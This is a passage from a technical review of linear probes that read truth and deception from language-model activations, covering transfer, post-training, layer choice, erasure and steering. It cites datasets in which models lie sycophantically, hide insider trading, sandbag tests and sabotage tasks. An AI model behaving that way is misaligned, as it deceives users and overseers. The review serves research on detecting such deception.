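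That probe might have detected which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day questions with their factual labels to the training data. The new probe kept working on general questions during long conversations, but it still reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. This happened after a role-play in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras, and after a discussion of whether it was conscious. The chakra case is clearer because the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is debatable. The model's replies also changed, from 78% correct on the chakra questions without the conversation to none correct after it.

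Choosing another layer would not have avoided the reversal, which appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as probes could detect factuality reliably, and persisted through the later layers. When two copies of the model argued about their own consciousness, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. Either way, probes trained on two datasets with identical questions could have opposite vectors if the conversations before those questions differed.

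Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the effect of adding a relevant passage to the prompt. In four models, they took the difference between the activations for a true and a false completion of the same statement, once with the passage and once without, and computed the angle between the two differences. The angle was close to 90° in early layers and smallest around layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in two smaller models.

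This angle measures how a passage changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, whether or not the statement is true. Adarsh and colleagues produced the two completions by telling the model either to support the statement or to refute it. Swapping the statement's truth label would reverse both differences and leave the angle between them unchanged.

### Base and chat models

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Ying and colleagues tested whether post-training changes the relation between ordinary truth and sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, then tested the probes on sycophantic lies.

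| Model | AUROC, base version | AUROC, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

If the scores are roughly Gaussian, d′ falls from about 0.9 to 0.4 in the larger model and to 0.3 in the smaller one. The probe vectors are also less similar in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

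The evidence is reasonably good for the Llama models, since a third, smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. In Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights. The weaker penalty may have let noise hide a real change, but a result that depends on the penalty is less reliable. The lies are also answers that a model changed, so if the base and chat versions each produced their own lies, the comparison involves different lies as well as different models.

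Post-training seems to change the truth direction for simple facts very little. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared difference-of-means probes from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with those from two post-trained versions. The vectors had high cosine similarity. For each of six topics, they trained probes on the other five and tested them on the chat model's activations. Depending on the topic, the base model's probe scored from 2.3 points lower to 3.8 points higher than the chat model's own. Adding either model's vector to the chat model's activations was about equally effective at changing its TRUE or FALSE answers.

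These results are compatible with those on sycophancy. Du and colleagues compared the same facts across versions of a model, whereas Ying and colleagues compared facts with lies within each version. The direction for facts could stay the same while the direction for sycophantic lies changes. But Du and colleagues used prompts with four labelled examples and took the activation just before the model answered, so some of the agreement may come from both versions preparing to output the same two words.

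Post-training can also make a single direction more predictive of truth. In Gemma-2-2B, Vicidomini's main direction had an AUROC of 0.78 in the base version and 0.88 in the chat version, while a full probe had an AUROC of about 0.88 in both. The amount of linearly readable information about truth hardly changed, but more of it lay along one direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the main direction's AUROC rose by only about 0.01.

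### Choosing layers for a comparison

A low cosine similarity or transfer score at one layer is evidence about that layer only, since a common direction may form later. A claim that the model lacks a shared feature should therefore be based on tests of every layer, or at least of layers across the model's whole depth. A coarse sweep may not be enough, because in most of the models that Ying and colleagues tested, transfer between ordinary truth and sycophantic lies peaked in the middle layers and again in the late layers. Testing a layer between those peaks would have made the two look less related.

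When a sweep is impractical, both probes should at least come from the same layer. In different models, the same layer number may correspond to different stages of processing. In Vicidomini's 14 models, the best layer for reading truth was between 36% and 63% of the way through. Base and chat versions of one model are easier to match. Ying and colleagues found that both versions had the same best layer in every pair. But the base versions lost more accuracy than the chat versions in later layers, so comparing them there would exaggerate the effect of post-training.

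The plain cosine between truth directions predicts transfer better at some layers than at others. In their follow-up on cosines, Ying and colleagues found that it accounted for 63% of the variation in transfer between truth datasets at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, but only 42% to 45% at layers 33, 50 and 65.

The best of many layers can have a high AUROC by chance. With 90 statements and no real signal, the AUROC at a single layer has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the highest AUROC among 29 independent layers would average about 0.62. Vicidomini found a slightly lower average with shuffled labels, probably because neighbouring layers are similar and therefore not independent.

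Researchers should therefore choose the layer on different data from those used for the final score. If they measure transfer from *A* to *B* at the layer where the probe does best on *B*, they have used *B*'s labels, and *B* no longer counts as an unseen dataset. They can instead choose the layer on a third dataset, or choose it on some of the facts in *B* and score the probe on the rest. The same applies when they are looking for disagreement, because the worst of 29 layers will also look worse than it really is.

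## Tests that can separate a missing feature from an overfit probe

When two probes fail on each other's datasets, the model may lack a shared feature or the probes may have missed it, even at the best layer and with a fixed prompt. More informative experiments change the data a probe learns from, or change the activations themselves. Researchers have tried several, and the two explanations usually predict different results:

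| Test | If the model has no shared feature | If the probes missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Train one probe on all the datasets | May fail, but can also succeed | Succeeds |
| Leave one dataset out of training | Chance on that dataset | Above chance |
| Build a probe for a new dataset from the old probe vectors | No better than using random vectors | Better than random vectors |
| Erase what separates true from false in one dataset | Other datasets unaffected | Other probes lose accuracy or transfer |
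| Train on more kinds of dataset | No gain on new kinds | Gain on new kinds |
| Push activations along a truth direction | Affects answers about its own dataset only | Affects answers about other datasets too |

### One probe for all the datasets

The simplest test is to train a joint probe on several datasets and score it on held-out statements from each. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a theoretical reason for doing this. They consider all the classifiers of some kind, such as all linear ones, and pick the one with the lowest sum of error rates on a source dataset and a target dataset. They call this classifier the ideal joint hypothesis and its summed error λ. Apart from a term for finite samples, they prove that every classifier of that kind satisfies

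target error ≤ source error + *D*/2 + λ.

The quantity *D* is large when two classifiers that nearly always agree on the source often disagree on the target. A probe for truth and a probe for a dataset-specific correlate are such a pair. If probes fail because they learned correlates, *D* is large and λ can be small. If no linear classifier works on both datasets, λ is large, and more source data will not help.

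The error rates of any joint probe put an upper limit on λ. If they are 2% and 5% on held-out statements from the two datasets, λ is at most about 0.07. A joint probe with high error rates is less informative, because a better one might exist. λ is also defined using one threshold for both datasets, so it can be large even when a common direction ranks the statements correctly in each.

Ying and colleagues trained a joint probe on ten datasets in Llama 3.3 70B: one for each of their five kinds of truth, the two datasets of lies described earlier, and three in which the model deceives in a role-play, conceals insider trading, or deliberately underperforms on a test ("sandbagging"). The joint probe did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe, even on the sycophantic lies that other probes had missed. Ying and colleagues conclude that transfer had failed because the individual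 probes only partly recovered the general direction.

The result shows that λ is small, but a small λ is not enough to establish a shared feature. For example, true statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted data, one of the ten datasets, so a feature for factual truth would score below chance on it. A joint probe that classifies both this dataset and ordinary facts must also use something else. It might use a feature for going against what the user expects, or add up several unrelated features.

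### How well a sum of unrelated features works

The main loophole in joint training is that a probe can succeed by summing unrelated features, as in the earlier example with twelve datasets. None of the papers discussed here calculates how much accuracy such a sum would lose, but the calculation is short. Suppose each of *k* datasets has its own truth direction, these directions are orthogonal, and a probe along each one separates its own dataset with the same d′. Suppose also that activations within a class vary equally in all directions.

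As noted earlier, the sum of the *k* unit vectors then has a separation of d′/√*k* on each dataset, because the vectors from the other datasets add only noise. This gives

AUROC = Φ(d′/√(2*k*)).

| Datasets (*k*) | AUROC, d′ = 4 | AUROC, d′ = 10 | AUROC, d′ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.98 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
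| 10 | 0.81 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Ten unrelated features would produce a visibly worse joint probe with a d′ of 4, but one that looks perfect with a d′ of 20. It is hard to tell which column applies to Llama 3.3 70B, because overfitting probably inflated the separations above 20 that Ying and colleagues report, and the held-out scores require a d′ of only about 2.3.

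Measuring d′ on held-out statements would make the test more sensitive than using AUROC, because d′ keeps growing after AUROC levels off near 1. If ten datasets have unrelated features, the joint probe's d′ should be about a third of each individual probe's, whereas it should hardly fall if the datasets share a feature.

Even this depends on the assumption of equal scatter. A feature for the truth of arithmetic might not vary among statements about cities, and so would add no noise to their scores. If every feature were inactive outside its own dataset, the sum would work as well on each dataset as that dataset's own feature. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions could be superpositions of domain-specific ones.

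### Leaving one dataset out

Researchers can train a joint probe on all datasets but one and test it on the one left out. If the probe is only a sum of unrelated features from the training datasets, its AUROC on the left-out dataset should be about 0.5. Bürger and colleagues' probe passed a version of this test that left out topics, as described earlier, but all their statements were short and simple.

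Liu and colleagues tried this in 2024 with much more varied data. They trained on 41 of 49 datasets, which covered 17 tasks, and tested on the other eight. Those eight came from three tasks absent from training: answering questions from memory, summarising, and completing sentences. The table shows average accuracy on the eight datasets in LLaMA-2-7B-chat, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
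|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The 41, plus the other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All of these, plus the test dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Probes trained without any data from the task scored about 20 points above chance. For logistic regression, this is two-thirds of its gain over chance when the training data included the test dataset. The difference-of-means probe did almost as well without the test dataset as with it. Its accuracy ranged from 58.5% on NQ to 82.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions. Its average was higher in LLaMA-2-13B-chat (73.9%) and Mistral-7B (77.1%).

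This is good evidence that the features are not completely unrelated, but it doesn't quite show a shared feature as defined here. Liu and colleagues trained the probe on a single vector that joined the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) from across the model. Their hyperplane may therefore combine signals from several layers without any one layer containing a common direction.

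*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports a less encouraging result. Probes trained on six question-answering tasks and tested on the seventh always did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself. With the default threshold, they accepted 52% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones on average, a balanced accuracy of 59%, so the signal looks weak but not zero. If the scores were Gaussian and the threshold equally strict for each task, these rates would imply a d′ of about 0.46 and an AUROC of 0.63. These are probably underestimates, because the threshold varied in strictness from task to task.

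The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both include NQ, where neither of Liu and colleagues' held-out probes exceeded 64%, so their higher average comes partly from other datasets. Liu and colleagues also trained on seven times as many datasets and labelled answers supplied to the model as right or wrong, whereas the seven-task study labelled the model's own answers.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* also tests a non-linear classifier made of 16 small neural networks and a gate that chose between them. It only matched the linear probes on left-out tasks, even when the researchers tuned it on the target task. The paper takes this to show that the limitation is intrinsic rather than due to the probe. But a more flexible classifier can learn the correlates of truth in six datasets just as easily as a linear one can. The result therefore rules out that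 the linear probes were too simple, but they may still have learned those correlates instead of truth.

Failure on a left-out dataset is generally weaker evidence that a shared truth feature is missing than success is that one exists. The six training tasks can share a correlate of truth that the seventh lacks, and training does not penalize a joint probe for using it.

### When surface cues transfer too

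A probe may succeed on a left-out dataset because that dataset shares a surface cue with the training datasets. Liu and colleagues generated many of their false answers with GPT-4-turbo but took the correct ones from the original datasets. A probe that detected GPT-4-turbo's style could therefore do well on a new task without detecting truth.

A joint probe could succeed on the dataset left out of its training by relying on surface features of the text, such as length. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tests a classifier that sees only surface features on 15 datasets. The classifier separated accurate from hallucinated answers in HaluEval's question-answering data with an AUROC of 0.973, largely because the hallucinated answers are much longer. On BoolQ and PIQA, two other question-answering datasets, it was close to chance (0.525 and 0.509). One can check for this problem by training the surface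 classifier on the same datasets as the joint probe and testing it on the one left out. If it is at chance there, surface cues of that kind cannot explain the probe's success.

A stricter control keeps the words identical. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on all the other datasets averaged an AUROC of about 0.92 on the one left out. That average omits the hardest dataset, in which the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

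In the omitted dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowledge. A rule that flagged every denial of knowledge, without looking at any activations, would have an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also scored only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which comprised 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On these replies, directions derived from having the model play honest and deceptive characters no longer did better at the middle layer than random directions could.

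To estimate the range of AUROCs expected by chance, they scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies and took the middle 95% of the results. Leave-one-out tests need a comparison like this too, because a random direction's AUROC can be far from 0.5 on a small or unusual dataset.

### Reusing old probe vectors on a new dataset

A probe can also fail on a new dataset because it combines useful directions in the wrong proportions. To test for this, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* takes the vectors θ₁, …, θ₆ of probes trained on six tasks and builds a probe for the seventh from them:

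θ = α₁θ₁ + … + α₆θ₆.

Only the six weights and the threshold are fitted to the seventh task's labelled answers. The resulting probe performed worse than one that could use all 3,584 dimensions. The paper concludes that the seventh direction lies outside the space spanned by the other six, and calls this direct evidence of orthogonality.

But a vector can lie outside that space and still be close to it. If every probe vector combines a shared part with a part specific to its dataset, no combination of the other six will reproduce the seventh exactly. The next table estimates how much of the target's separation a restricted probe would keep, assuming equal scatter and a d′ of 4 for the target's own probe. The calculation is not from the paper.

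| The six vectors available | Share of d′ kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal to the target's vector | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random, 3,584 dimensions | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Random, 100 dimensions | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Cosine of 0.3 with the target's vector and each other | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Target's own vector among them | 1 | 0.998 |

To test for a shared feature, it is informative to compare the six learned vectors with six random ones drawn from the directions in which activations vary. A weighted combination of the learned vectors should do worse than the target's own probe whether or not there is a shared feature. It can also do better than chance without one, because even random vectors can be useful when the weights are fitted to the target's labels.

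Fitting the weights can also give a vector θ a negative weight, which reverses its sign. If the combination works on the seventh task only because of that reversal, it may fail on the task θ was learned on. Researchers should therefore test the final combination on all seven tasks.

The paper's other argument for orthogonality is that the sum of all seven vectors performed only slightly worse than each task's own probe. But summing identical vectors would do no harm, as noted earlier, and summing orthogonal ones should make performance worse. Suppose a task's own probe has an AUROC of 0.85 and the activations vary equally in every direction. The sum would score 0.65 on that task if the seven vectors were orthogonal, 0.74 if every pair had a cosine of 0.3, and 0.85 if all seven were identical. A small loss therefore suggests that the vectors overlap, unless the vectors for other tasks add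 little noise because the task's activations hardly vary along them.

### Removing the parts of a probe that do not transfer

Another approach keeps the weights that a probe learned on its original dataset and removes the dimensions that hurt transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They projected each activation onto the first 100 principal components of the role-play data, then added components to the probe one at a time, choosing the one that most improved performance on the target dataset. They learned the weights only from role-play data.

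| Target | Original probe | About 15 chosen components | Probe trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report to manager | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

With the right components, weights learned from role-play performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the target. Using the same number of highest-variance components worked much less well. In both datasets, the original probe had apparently learned a useful direction along with others that made it perform worse.

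Yoo and Skapars used the target's labels to choose the components, although they scored the probe on target examples they had not used for the selection. Choosing components this way could produce a probe that works on the target even if role-play and the target had nothing in common. Their differences between honest and deceptive answers would still have the same sign on about half the components, and one could select those.

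A rough calculation, not from the paper, suggests this does not explain the whole result. If the two sets of differences were independent and spread evenly over 100 components, the best selection would keep about 54% of the target probe's d′. That would give AUROCs of about 0.79 for insider trading and 0.73 for sandbagging, well below the observed 0.929 and 0.832. The actual differences may be less evenly spread, so rerunning the selection with shuffled role-play labels would be a better check.

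Yoo and Skapars also selected components without using target labels. A language model described each component from examples that scored high or low on it, then rated how well it was likely to generalise. The 19 top-rated components gave 0.881 on insider trading but 0.662 on sandbagging. The insider-trading result is the stronger evidence for a missed feature, since nobody had fitted the selection to that dataset.

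### Erasing directions

Erasure means removing the information that separates true from false in a dataset and checking which probes still work. Ying and colleagues used two erasure methods.

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a probe, deletes the component of every activation along its vector, and trains a new probe on what is left. If *ŵ* is the probe vector scaled to length 1, each deletion replaces the activation *h* with

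*h* − (*ŵ*·*h*)*ŵ*.

Repeating this produces a series of orthogonal directions.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, that leaves a linear probe nothing to learn. For a true/false label, it replaces *h* with

*h* − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ)]/[δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the class means, Σ the covariance and μ the overall mean. It moves each activation along δ, by an amount that the Fisher vector Σ⁻¹δ determines. Afterwards the mean activations of true and false statements are identical.

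INLP does not usually achieve this in one step. In the earlier example with δ = (1, 1) and variances of 1 and 9, deleting the Fisher direction (1, 1/9) leaves the class means slightly apart, and a second probe gets an AUROC of 0.58. INLP would count two truth directions, although truth shifts the activations along only one vector. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not an ideal erasure method, but use it because it finds many accurate directions.

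The first stage applies INLP to all the datasets together, which yields directions that work on all of them, and then to groups of similar datasets. The second stage deletes all of these directions and applies INLP to each dataset separately. The first five joint directions were accurate on every dataset, with the first scoring from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. The directions from the second stage were accurate on their own dataset and mostly near chance on the others.

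The last stage shows that the layer contains dataset-specific information in addition to any shared information. This helps explain why individual probes transfer badly, since training on one dataset does not favor the general directions over the dataset-specific ones.

Even if INLP finds five general directions, each could be a sum of separate features, one from each dataset. If each dataset had just one truth direction, unrelated to the others and equally strong, deleting their sum would leave no direction that works on all of them, because the remaining separations along any direction would add up to zero and some would have the wrong sign. But if each dataset had five truth-related directions, INLP could find five different sums. A single shared feature would not produce five directions either, apart from the kind of remnant in the example. So truth-related information seems to be spread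 over several directions, but we can't tell from their number whether the datasets share any.

To look for partial sharing, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase the information about one kind of truth, then retrained all the probes and measured transfer again. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, so none of them depended on the erased information. But some no longer transferred to datasets they had transferred to before, and which transfers failed varied with the kind of truth erased.

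Some of the five kinds seem to share features that the others lack. If all five relied only on one common direction, erasing it for one kind would have ruined every probe, whereas erasing one of five entirely separate features should not have disturbed transfer among the rest. The shared features need not represent truth, because LEACE removes everything that linearly separates true from false in the chosen dataset, including dataset-specific correlates. For example, if false definitions contain "not" more often than true ones do, erasing the truth of definitions also removes some information about "not", and probes that had relied on that word would transfer differently.

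Ying and colleagues also estimate how much information each possible group of datasets shares. They model a transfer score as the sum of contributions from the directions that two datasets have in common, then find the smallest total amount of shared and separate information that fits the scores. The result assigns the most information to groups of three to six datasets. They describe this as mathematical validation of their hypothesis, which seems too strong. A direction adds the same amount to the total whether one dataset uses it or six do, so minimizing the total tends to favor shared directions whenever they fit the scores equally well.

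### More statements or more kinds of dataset

Learning curves can help identify why a joint probe fails on a left-out dataset, provided they vary the number of statements and the number of datasets separately.

| Main cause of failure | Adding statements of the same kinds | Adding new kinds of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Improves transfer | Improves transfer |
| Dataset-specific correlates | Little effect | Improves transfer |
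| Missing shared feature | Little effect | Little effect |

New kinds of dataset help because their correlates differ, while a shared feature stays the same. We can estimate the size of the gain from the earlier picture in which each dataset's vector has a shared part and a specific part. Suppose all the vectors have the same length, every pair has the same cosine *c*, and activations scatter equally. The sum of *k* of them then has a cosine of

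*c*√*k*/√(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

with the vector of a new dataset. If the new dataset's own probe has a d′ of 4, the AUROC of the sum is:

| Cosine between datasets | Trained on 1 | Trained on 6 | Trained on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

A weak common component can therefore be nearly undetectable in pairwise transfer but clear with forty datasets. The more the datasets overlap, the earlier most of the improvement comes, and if they have nothing in common, the curve stays flat.

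Liu and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and the number of examples per dataset. Accuracy on the left-out tasks generally rose as they went from one training task to 14. Ten examples per dataset, or about 400 in total across 41 datasets, worked about as well as 800 per dataset, so sampling noise probably didn't limit these probes. This pattern suggests that the probes relied partly on features that merely correlate with truth, and that training on a wider mixture of tasks partly cancels them. But some of the added tasks may have resembled the test tasks, which one could check by adding the tasks in several random orders.

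A learning curve can look flat because it covers too few training examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026) measures how well probes detect sabotage by AI agents, and finds that AUROC was still rising at about 153,000 training examples. Going from 39,000 examples to the full set improved AUROC in all 12 combinations tested, nine of them by more than sampling error could explain. Detecting sabotage is a different task from detecting falsehood, but the result is a reason not to rule out sampling noise because a curve looks flat over a few hundred statements.

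Variety also helps most when it breaks a particular correlation. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plainly worded examples failed when the style changed, but adding four styles to the training data was enough for them to work on styles they had not seen. The features the probes used were therefore separable from style, but the probes still tracked the wrong property. They detected whether the prompt asked the model to deceive, even when its output was correct. Instructions to deceive were correlated with deceptive outputs in every training style, so adding styles could not remove that correlation.

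*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) targets the correlation with instructions more directly by training a probe on examples in which the two conflict. On replies from models playing characters with false beliefs, this probe had an AUROC of 0.98, while most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. It scored 0.976 on a variant of the test where many earlier probes dropped sharply, and it was the only probe that stayed above 0.9 in all three models tested. These results suggest that the earlier probes had missed a usable direction, though the new training examples may also have resembled the test more closely than the old ones.

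### Steering the model

The tests so far measure what a probe can read from the activations, but a model may contain readable information that has no effect on its output. Steering checks for an effect by adding a truth direction to the activations and measuring how the model's answers change. If a direction learned from number comparisons changes answers about Spanish words, the model uses something common to both kinds of statement.

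Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2 with directions from several datasets besides cities. The table shows how far each direction moved false Spanish translations towards TRUE, on the scale described earlier, where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete change.

| Direction learned from | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
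| cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| cities and neg_cities | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| larger_than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| larger_than and smaller_than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| likely | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to its steering effect. In the first four rows, the two kinds of probe classified translations about equally well, but their steering effects in the 13B model differed by a factor of two to six. Adding smaller_than to larger_than made the probe more accurate on translations but reduced its steering effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26.

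Part of the gap between the two kinds of probe may come from differences in the lengths of the vectors added. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's activation would make its own probe give the same output as for the average true statement. A difference-of-means vector then has length |δ|, the full distance between the class means. Any other vector has length |δ| times the cosine between it and δ, so a logistic-regression vector with a cosine of 0.3 would be less than a third as long. Using the same length for every vector would separate the effect of direction from the effect of length.

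The last row of the table is the bigger problem for interpretation. The likely dataset has no true or false statements, and its probes classify truth poorly. Its difference-of-means direction still scored 0.70 in the 13B model and 0.68 in the 70B model, close to or above the scores for the cities direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because likely translations are nearly always true. Whatever the reason, a direction can change the model's judgements of truth without being a truth direction, so a strong effect across datasets does not by itself establish a shared truth feature. Steering the other way, from TRUE to FALSE, separated the likely and cities directions somewhat better in the 70B model, where likely scored 0.27 and cities 0.89.

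Ying and colleagues compared general and domain-specific directions from their two-stage procedure in Llama 3.1 8B. For 1,024 factual questions, they paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how steering changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

On average, the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Since these are logarithms, the odds of the correct answer rose by only about 5% and fell by only about 7%. The effects were larger when the model was already confident, at about +0.10 and −0.11. Effects of this size are hard to interpret without random directions of the same length for comparison.

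Ying and colleagues offer one explanation that does not account for the harm, which is that the general direction is only a sum of domain-specific ones and the model uses just the separate parts. A step along the sum of 14 orthogonal directions moves the activation along each of them about a quarter as far as a step of the same length along that direction alone. If the effects add up, the total should be about +0.19, a larger benefit than the average direction gives by itself.

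Their other explanation better explains why the general direction harmed factual answers. That direction also had to work on sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to sycophancy harmed factual answers even more. Mixing it in could turn a small benefit into a loss. If so, leaving sycophancy out of the joint training should make the general direction helpful, or at least harmless. The existing result does not show that facts in different domains lack a shared feature, because the direction tested was a compromise between facts and sycophancy, which are quite different.
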